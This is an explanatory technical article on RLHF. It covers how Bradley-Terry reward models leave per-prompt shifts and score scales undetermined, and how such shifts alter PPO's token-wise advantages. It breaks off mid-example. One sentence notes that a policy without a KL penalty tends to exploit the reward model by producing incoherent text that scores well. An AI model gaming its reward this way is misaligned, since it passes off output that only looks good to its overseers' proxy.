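# PPO and reward models trained on comparisons: reward shift, reward scale and token-wise updates

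## How comparisons become a training signal for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. These judgements are usually comparisons, in which a labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives each answer a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. Most early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from outside language research. OpenAI had used it to train the program that mastered the video game Dota 2.

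The reward model is trained on comparisons, which show how two answers to the same prompt differ, but PPO uses the score that each answer gets on its own. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) criticises PPO for this mismatch. How much it matters depends on what happens in each stage of training.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training starts with a model that has been trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, such a model may well continue with more questions. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers until it replies. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this stage used about 10,000 examples in the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022, and later recipes use around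 a million. Developers then keep two copies of the resulting model. They freeze one as the reference policy and continue training the other, which is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action, and here the actions are tokens.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests politely acknowledging the delay and giving a reason and a new date. The other tells the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller prefers the first. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one.

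The second stage turns many such choices into a scoring function. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small extra layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token to a single number, $r(x, y)$.

Nobody tells the reward model what that number should be. Developers instead assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which ties the scores to the chance that one response beats another:

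$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One route to the formula, as Zeng and colleagues explain, is to suppose that a labeller perceives the quality of each response with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the sigmoid comes out exactly. (In the paper by Wu and colleagues the last expression has the two scores swapped, so that a better score would lower the chance of winning. This is a slip, and their training formula has the right order.)

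The reward model then learns by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the polite reply 1.5 and the curt one 0.3. The difference is 1.2, the predicted chance that the polite reply wins is about 77 per cent, and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.46 and the correction to the difference would be more than three times as strong. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would have produced the same loss as 1.5 and 0.3.

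### What the third stage maximises

In the third stage the labellers drop out. The policy writes fresh responses to a set of prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

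Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, the policy tends to exploit the reward model, which only approximates the labellers' judgments, and can end up producing incoherent text that scores well.

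Maximising this is awkward because the reward arrives only after the policy has sampled a response, and nobody can differentiate through a random draw. The policy gradient gets around the difficulty. For a fixed reward $R(x,y)$, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

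The right-hand side is an average over samples, so a program can estimate it by drawing some responses, computing the change in the network's weights that would make each response more likely, and multiplying that change by the response's reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same formula also works one token at a time.

The raw estimate is noisy. Both example replies have positive scores, 1.5 for the polite one and 0.3 for the curt one, so sampling either reply pushes its probability up. The push is five times as strong for the polite reply, and because probabilities sum to one, the polite reply gains at the curt reply's expense over many samples. But a batch containing only the curt reply makes that reply more likely.

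The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, some estimate of the reward one should expect for this prompt. With a baseline of 0.9 the two replies carry weights of +0.6 and −0.6, and now each sample moves its own probability in a sensible direction. The subtraction does not bias the gradient, because the term it adds averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

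The argument requires that the baseline not depend on the response being evaluated, though it may depend on the prompt. The argument also applies only to the average update, and two different baselines generally give different updates on any one batch of samples.

The difference is the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

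### One PPO step, in order

PPO treats every token as an action and requires an advantage for each. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the polite reply has only three tokens.

The policy first samples the reply, and the program records the probability the policy assigned to each token. These probabilities come from the "old" policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a snapshot used for one batch. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ differs from the reference policy, which dates from before reinforcement learning began.

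Next the reward model scores the finished reply, once: 1.5. The score goes to the last token, and the earlier tokens get nothing from the reward model. (When a response hits the length limit before it ends, developers commonly assign a penalty instead, since Lambert describes reward-model scores for truncated answers as unpredictable.)

Training then subtracts a KL penalty from each token's reward. The penalty is $\beta$ times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and differences of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, the three tokens have rewards of −0.02, 0.01 and 1.46, where the last includes the reward model's score of 1.5.

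The critic, also called the value function $V$, is another network, usually as large as the policy. It predicts how much reward is still to come, given the prompt and the tokens so far. For example, the critic might predict 0.9 before the first token, 1.0 before the second and 1.2 before the third. With the critic, PPO needs four language models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

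Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) combines the rewards and the predictions. It starts from the critic's one-step error at each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward and $V_t$ the prediction before it; after the final token the prediction is zero. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. In RLHF it is normally 1, because the score is a verdict on the whole reply and there is no good reason to count early tokens for less. The advantage of a token is its own error plus the later ones, each weighted down by its distance:

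$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back through the tokens the final reward has a direct effect. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic $V_t$ | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
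| 1 | −0.02 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the first token's advantage is all the reward that followed (1.45) minus the critic's opening prediction (0.9). This uses the actual rewards, so it carries the noise of a single sampled reply. At $\lambda = 0$ a token's advantage depends on the critic's predictions just before and just after it, which is less noisy but wrong wherever the critic is wrong. Values in between balance noise against bias.

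PPO now changes the policy. To get more than one gradient step out of each batch, it has to correct for the fact that an older version of the policy wrote the samples, and it does so with the importance ratio, the new probability of a token divided by the recorded one: $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. It then maximises, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

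The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, often 0.8 and 1.2. All three tokens in the example have positive advantages, so PPO raises their probabilities, but a token's gradient drops to zero once the token is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when the batch was sampled. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient drops to zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, such as above 1.2 for a token with a negative advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects it.

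Clipping matters less in practice than its reputation might suggest. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so a run that takes only one step per batch never clips anything. Lambert reports that developers of language models often run PPO this way. The Allen Institute for AI took four steps per batch for its open Tülu 3 models at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion to keep training stable.

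The critic learns from the same batch. Its training target at each token is its old prediction plus the advantage. For the first token here, the old prediction was 0.9 and the target is about 1.41. The critic's update reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the target. Then the policy samples new responses, and the cycle repeats.

### The two complaints, and where they apply

Wu and colleagues first object that PPO's updates depend on parts of the reward that the comparisons do not determine. Two reward models can agree about every pair of responses, and so fit the labellers' choices equally well, while one gives all replies to the professor prompt much higher scores than the other does. PPO can then make different updates with the two models, even if it starts from the same critic and uses the same samples. Wu and colleagues present this as another source of instability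 in PPO, which is already known to be sensitive to reward scaling, the KL penalty and critic initialisation.

The P3O paper also argues that PPO's token-wise updates add complexity the problem does not require. Labellers compare whole responses and the reward model scores whole responses, but PPO assigns credit token by token, which requires a critic and GAE. P3O instead compares the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and treats each response as a single action.

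Neither objection applies to all of the reinforcement learning that developers now do on language models. The fastest-growing kind since late 2024 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs its code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Most such set-ups have no reward model. A score of 1 means the same thing on every prompt, so the first objection largely does not apply. The second applies just as much, because credit still has to be distributed from a single score across a solution of many thousands of tokens.

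Developers still use reward models trained on comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness, clarity and judgement in writing to a professor. Lambert treats this preference tuning as a standard part of training alongside RLVR, and notes that reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF. A single run can also use both kinds of reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in early 2025, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. By 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, were training separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one model. The choice of reward can differ between specialists. It is hard to say how much the leading closed models rely on comparison-trained rewards, because their developers do not publish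 full training recipes.

Preference tuning does not always involve PPO. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), popular in open models since late 2023, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Some developers use a prompted language model as the judge, though Lambert finds that such judges tend to score below trained reward models on benchmarks for the task. Many developers who do train against a reward model have replaced PPO with algorithms that drop the critic and compare several responses to the same prompt. Wu and colleagues' complaints apply in full to the setup they studied in 2023, in which PPO, with its critic, optimises the policy against a reward model fitted to comparisons.

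## What comparisons leave undetermined in a reward model

Wu and colleagues write that PPO has to calibrate the reward scale, by which they mean the general level of a prompt's scores, such as whether replies to the professor prompt score around 1 or around 100. Elsewhere, "scale" usually means the size of the differences between scores, such as whether the polite reply beats the curt one by 1.2 points or by 12. Comparisons carry no information about the level, and although they do carry information about the size of the differences, reward-model training often loses it.

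### The level of a prompt's scores

Add a constant $c(x)$, a prompt-dependent shift, to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$, and it cancels from the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Longer rankings leave the same ambiguity in the reward as pairwise comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to a ranking of $K$ responses, treats the ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all $K$, then the best of those left, and so on.

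$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by $e^{c(x)}$, and the probability stays the same.

If the Bradley-Terry model is right and the probability for every pair of responses to the same prompt is known, the reward is determined except for a shift that can depend on the prompt. Suppose two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ give the same probabilities. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, they also give the same score differences, so $r - r'$ has the same value for all responses to a given prompt.

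Comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt because no chain of comparisons links responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. Each model had played over 26,000 matches on average, so a path of shared opponents connects any two models, and only one constant, shared by all the scores, is undetermined. In reward modelling, the items compared are individual responses, and each typically appears in a single comparison. That gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The reward model can still score responses because it is a network that predicts scores from the text, so what it learns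 from one pair carries over to similar ones.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe a reward model as a separate Bradley-Terry model for every prompt, all sharing one set of weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. Any feature with the same value on both sides of every comparison drops out of such a regression, including all features that depend only on the prompt.

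Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, made the shift the basis of a definition. Two reward functions are equivalent if $r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$ for some function $f$ of the prompt alone. Their Lemma 1 states that equivalent reward functions produce the same preference probabilities, which is the cancellation above. Their Lemma 2 states that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. To see why, put the shifted reward into that objective for one prompt:

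$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)+c(x)$$

Every policy gains the same $c(x)$, so the best policy is still the best. The optimum also has a closed form, which is useful later:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

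The shift multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ and disappears.

By Lemma 2, the level doesn't affect the end point of ideal training, but the lemma doesn't cover the individual steps that PPO takes on the way there. This question doesn't arise in DPO, which writes the reward as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The probabilities in $\pi$ have to sum to one for each prompt, which fixes the level. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards has a member of this form, found by subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$.

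### Where a trained network gets its level from

A separate reward model has no such constraint. Its final layer computes the reward as $r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$, where $h$ is the internal state at the last token, $w$ is a weight vector, and $b$ is a constant that some implementations leave out. Because $b$ cancels from every difference between rewards, the Bradley-Terry loss never changes it from its starting value.

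The rest of the level moves as a by-product of learning the differences. Hong and colleagues work out the gradients for a pair: training pushes the internal state of the chosen response along $w$ and that of the rejected response the opposite way, by equal amounts. If the two states could move independently, the pair's average score would stay where it was. They can't, since the same weights produce both, and the final layer moves too. One gradient step on $w$ with step size $\eta$ changes the average score of the pair by

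$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\lVert h_w\rVert^2-\lVert h_l\rVert^2\big),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

The reward level, which labellers did not judge, rises if the chosen response happens to have the longer internal vector and falls if it has the shorter one.

How far $c(x)$ varies between prompts in a working reward model has to be found empirically, and the usual tests don't measure it. Every response to a prompt has the same $c(x)$ in its score, so $c(x)$ affects neither accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one, nor best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The variation in one model's average score across prompts isn't enough either, since it mixes the arbitrary part with real differences in how well the prompts get answered. A cleaner test would be to train two reward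 models on the same comparisons from different random seeds, subtract one's scores from the other's, and measure how much the average difference changes from prompt to prompt.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained the kind of models this would need, but they measured disagreements within prompts. They trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. A shift can't change which summary scores highest, so these models disagreed about the differences between rewards. The proof that comparisons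 leave only the shift $c(x)$ undetermined assumes known probabilities for every pair of responses. A real dataset covers a few pairs per prompt, so for other responses the network determines much more than $c(x)$.

### A score gap is a log-odds

Shifting all the scores for a prompt changes no predicted preference, but doubling them does. Inverting the sigmoid gives

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}$$

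so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins. A gap of 1 means that labellers prefer it 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. If labellers actually split 73 to 27, a reward model with a gap of 2 is wrong, and the loss corrects it.

This works only because labellers disagree. The sigmoid assumes that their random errors of judgement have a fixed spread. In Sun and colleagues' version, the difference between a labeller's two errors follows a standard logistic distribution. If the errors have a spread $b$ instead, the winning probability is $\sigma$ applied to the utility difference divided by $b$, and the reward model learns the utilities in units of $b$, which measures the labellers' inconsistency. With labellers whose errors have half the spread, the correct scores for the same responses are twice as far apart.

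The reward gaps inferred from comparisons also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, as in the Thurstone model of 1927, the preference probability follows the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. The two assumptions nearly agree when preferences are close to even, but differ when they are lopsided. A 99 per cent preference implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73 per cent preference does under the logistic assumption, but only 3.8 times as large under the normal one.

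Score gaps are also hard to estimate when one response is almost always preferred. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward network's estimates of score differences converge to the true ones given enough comparisons, but their error bound contains the factor $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is roughly the preference probability. Estimating a preference probability of 73 per cent as 72 changes the estimated score gap by 0.05, while estimating 99 per cent as 98 changes it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

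The scale of the reward affects the policy. In the closed form above, the reward appears only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient. Best-of-$n$ needs only the correct order of responses, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is all a reward model has to get right. But an algorithm that maximises average reward against a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores, which determine how much probability moves from the second-best response to the best.

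### How the scale becomes arbitrary

Suppose ten labellers judge one pair and seven prefer the first response. The average loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$, where it equals 0.61. A gap of 5 raises the average loss to 1.5, because each of the three dissenting labels then has a loss of about 5.

When a pair has only one label, no other label on that pair can contradict it, so the loss keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ grows. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it has no minimum. Contradictory labels on similar pairs can still limit the gap, since the network generalises between them. But a network with several billion weights, trained for long enough, can fit nearly every label separately, including the noise, and then disagreement between labels no longer limits the gaps. They keep growing, but more and more slowly, because the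 gradient $\sigma(-\Delta)$ shrinks as $\Delta$ increases. If gradient descent acted directly on one gap, getting from 5 to 10 would take about 140 times as long as getting from 0 to 5. The reward scale then depends on when training stops and on the learning rate and regularisation, and no longer on how much the labellers disagreed.

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model-written responses, and tracked the two quantities that make up a reward gap. The length of the final layer's weight vector stayed close to its initial value of 1. The distance between the internal states of the chosen and rejected responses grew throughout the single pass over the data, and a minority of pairs ended up very far apart. They interpret this growth as the same overconfidence seen in ordinary classifiers, and argue that it makes reward models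 less reliable on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar models.

The growth isn't even across kinds of prompt. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper first released in December 2025, break down the size of the update that one pair causes:

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert\;\le\;k\,\cdot\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\cdot\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the prediction error, which should affect the size of the update. The last factor is the distance between the two internal states, which has little to do with how wrong the model is. The relation is exact for the final layer, with $k=1$, and is an upper bound for the rest of the network under a smoothness assumption. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, Xie and colleagues found that updates grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. The smallest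 distances and the weakest updates were in the reasoning category, where a correct program and a broken one may differ by a single line. A refusal and a dangerous answer differ widely, and such pairs get large updates even when the model already ranks them correctly.

With a final layer of length 1, the distance between two responses' internal states also limits the gap between their scores. A reward model could easily score the working program only slightly above the broken one, though any programmer would choose the working one every time, and score a polite answer far above a blunt one, though people are split on which is better. Multiplying all the scores by the same number would not fix this.

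NormBT, the paper's remedy, weights each pair's loss by a running average of the distances divided by the pair's own distance. On 80,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection, it raised the reasoning accuracy of a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2B from 75.4 to 80.7 per cent, and the average over all categories from 72.3 to 73.6. A model built on Llama 3.2 3B improved by similar amounts, but on a second dataset it gained 7.6 points on reasoning and lost 2.2 on chat. Without the running average, the Gemma model's overall accuracy dropped to 67.8. NormBT changes how fast the model learns each gap but not the gap's target value. The weight is the same whichever response the labeller picks, so the ideal gap is still the log-odds, and with one unopposed label per pair there is still no finite optimum.

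Developers can also ask labellers how strongly they prefer the winner, convert the answers into a margin $m$, and train on $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. A pair with a strong preference then needs a reward gap larger by $m$ to reach the same loss, so part of the scale comes from the developers' choice of $m$. A later variant multiplies the loss by $m$, which only gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner. Neither version limits the size of the gaps, and both depend only on reward differences, which leaves the overall level of the rewards undetermined. When Xie and colleagues tried these methods on Unified-Feedback, one of the four reward models trained with margins was 0.3 points more accurate than with the plain loss, and the other three were 0.4 to 1.1 points less accurate. They suggest that the less accurate models may have overfitted to noisy margin labels.

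A hinge loss, $\max(0,\,m-\Delta)$, does impose a ceiling, because a pair stops contributing once its reward gap $\Delta$ reaches $m$. The margin $m$ then sets the reward scale, and the gap can no longer be interpreted as log-odds. Hong and colleagues include this loss among their baselines.

### Penalties that centre the scores

Eisenstein and colleagues needed to fix the level because they were combining several reward models. One cautious method is to take the lowest score from any model, since the others may not overrate a response that one model overrates. Suppose one model scores the polite and curt replies 1.5 and 0.3, and a second scores them 11.5 and 12.0. The minimum is the first model's score both times. The second model's preference for the curt reply has no effect, only because its scores for this prompt are at least ten points higher. Medians have the same problem. A plain average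 is safe, because shifts in the models' scores move the average equally for every reply to the prompt.

Their solution is to add a small penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign on an objective to be maximised, where it should be a minus. The original loss does not depend on the shift, so even a tiny $\eta$ is enough to determine it. For a prompt with a single pair, the penalty pulls the two scores to equal distances either side of zero without changing the gap between them. With three ranked responses, it also affects the gaps, because all three pair sums can be zero only if all three scores are zero. This is a good reason to keep $\eta$ small.

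Centring sets zero, by convention, midway between the responses labelled for each prompt. It doesn't show which prompts have good answers, because both labelled responses may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. During reinforcement learning, the policy also writes new responses, which may be better than the labelled ones by different amounts on different prompts. Reward models trained on judgements of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't have this problem, because the label itself sets the level of the reward.

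Sun and colleagues propose something close to that for preference data. They label one response in each pair a winner and the other a loser, then train an ordinary classifier on the single responses. The reward is the classifier's log-odds that a response is a winner. Since every prompt has as many winners as losers, this should centre each prompt's scores near zero without any penalty. In their experiments, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

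Hong and colleagues use a looser constraint, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which penalises the square of the average score over a whole training batch. Within one batch this fixes a single number. A prompt whose scores average +5 and one whose scores average −5 cancel out and incur no penalty. Batches are random, though, and over many of them the expected penalty comes to

$$\mu^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{|B|}$$

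where $m$ is the average score of a pair, $\mu$ is its mean over the data and $|B|$ is the number of pairs in a batch. So there is some pressure against differences in level between prompts, but it is weaker than the pressure on the overall mean by a factor of the batch size. The paper is also not consistent about what the penalty is. The gradient it derives is proportional to each response's own score, and that is the gradient of the average squared score, which would shrink the scale as well as centre the level.

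In the paper that introduced BSR, reward models of 8 billion parameters trained with it were over 5 per cent more accurate on complex preference tasks than existing models of that size. A policy trained against such a model gained 7 per cent in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat responses, while writing 40 per cent less. These gains can't come from fixing the level, because the policy was trained with RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, so any $c(x)$ cancels before it reaches the update. Better-behaved score differences are a likelier explanation. Xie and colleagues found no benefit when they tried BSR on the Gemma model, where average accuracy was 72.2 per cent with it and 72.3 per cent without.

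### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts directly shows how the prompts' reward levels relate. If a labeller compares $y_1$, a response to prompt $x_1$, with $y_2$, a response to prompt $x_2$, the loss contains $r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)$, and shifting the reward by $c(x)$ adds $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$ to this difference. With enough such comparisons to connect all the prompts, only one constant for the entire dataset remains free.

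Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason: they are easier to label correctly. Two responses sampled from the same model for the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, so labellers often choose wrongly. If quality varies within a prompt about as much as labellers err, only about 67 per cent of labels are correct, and reaching 84 per cent requires ten times the variance in quality. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average. For quality distributions that are symmetric with a single peak, they prove that labels across prompts are at least as accurate in expectation as labels within them.

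The experiments support this. Sun and colleagues trained some reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt and others on pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset. They used 40,000 comparisons on each of two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, with responses from six language models. Each reward model then selected the best of 500 responses, and those trained on pairs from the whole dataset selected better ones. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and mostly vanished when the experimenters paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Pairs of randomly sampled responses to the same prompt, which developers normally have, resembled the pairs of similar quality.

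Best-of-500 selection compares responses to the same prompt, so these results show that the reward models learned better differences between those responses, but not whether they learned the right reward level for each prompt. The "labeller" was also another reward model, which can score any response to any prompt and so can compare a recipe with a proof as easily as two recipes. If that model had been trained on comparisons within prompts, its comparisons across prompts would include its own arbitrary shift for each prompt, and the new model would learn those shifts. A person asked whether a good email to a professor is better than a passable sonnet would first have to decide what the question means, and different people might well decide differently.

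## How an arbitrary shift in the reward changes PPO's update

Two reward models that differ only by a prompt-dependent shift $c(x)$ have the same Bradley-Terry loss, and the same policy maximises the KL-regularised objective for both. Wu and colleagues ask whether an algorithm training towards that policy also makes the same updates with either reward model.

### Theorem 2 and its condition

Under their Definition 2, an algorithm is invariant if it updates the policy identically for any two equivalent reward functions, given a fixed set of prompts and responses. Theorem 2 states that P3O and DPO are invariant and that PPO is not, "given the same initialization of V", meaning that the critic starts from the same weights whichever reward function PPO uses. The proof also assumes that the policy and the critic have separate parameters, so the critic's loss can't change the policy directly.

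This strict definition compares single updates on the same samples, so an algorithm fails it even if the differences average out over many batches. A plain policy gradient with a fixed baseline fails too. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't show that PPO ends up with a different policy, or a worse one. Wu and colleagues do claim that two equivalent reward models can lead PPO to different outcomes. But their experiments compare PPO with other algorithms on the same reward model, and their ablations vary P3O's clipping and KL coefficient. They don't report a direct test, which would be to add a random constant to each prompt's rewards and run PPO again.

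The paper illustrates the theorem with a single-token response, whose advantage is $r(x,y)-V(x)$. If the reward rises by $c(x)$, the advantage stays the same only if the critic's prediction also rises by $c(x)$. A critic that starts from the same weights with or without the shift makes the same predictions on the first batch, so the advantage rises by $c(x)$.

### How much of the shift reaches each token

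For longer responses, the effect depends on GAE. Number the tokens from 1 to $T$ and hold the critic fixed. The reward model's score enters only at the last token, so adding $c(x)$ to it changes only one of the critic's errors:

$$\delta_T=r_T-V_T\quad\longrightarrow\quad \delta_T+c(x)$$

The advantage of token $t$ is $\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1}+\dots+(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\delta_T$. Its last term has the weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$, so

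$$A'_t=A_t+(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,c(x)$$

Wu and colleagues print the exponent as $T-t+1$, which can't be right, although the theorem holds either way. At $\lambda=0$, that exponent would remove the shift from every token, including the last, but in their own one-token example the whole shift reaches the advantage. The mistake probably comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced PPO, which gives the same exponent in its formula for GAE. The last error in that formula is $\delta_{T-1}$, so the exponent should be $T-t-1$.

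In a response of 100 tokens, with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the last token receives the whole shift and the first receives $0.95^{99}$ of it, or about 0.6 per cent. The share halves about every 14 tokens back from the end and averages 20 per cent over the response.

The shift can change the sign of an advantage. The three tokens of the polite reply to the professor had advantages of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.26 at $\lambda=0.95$. If both replies' scores are lowered by 2, from 1.5 and 0.3 to −0.5 and −1.7, the polite reply still scores 1.2 points higher, but with the same critic its advantages become −1.29, −1.44 and −1.74. PPO then lowers the probability of every token in the reply that the labeller preferred.

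### Two prompts in one batch

The shift on one prompt can also affect the update on another, because PPO implementations commonly whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, describes this step in training the Allen Institute's models.

Suppose prompts A and B each have two one-token responses, scored 1 and 0, and the critic predicts 0 for both prompts. Suppose we then add 5 to both of A's scores. The example divides by the population standard deviation, as does the code in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024).

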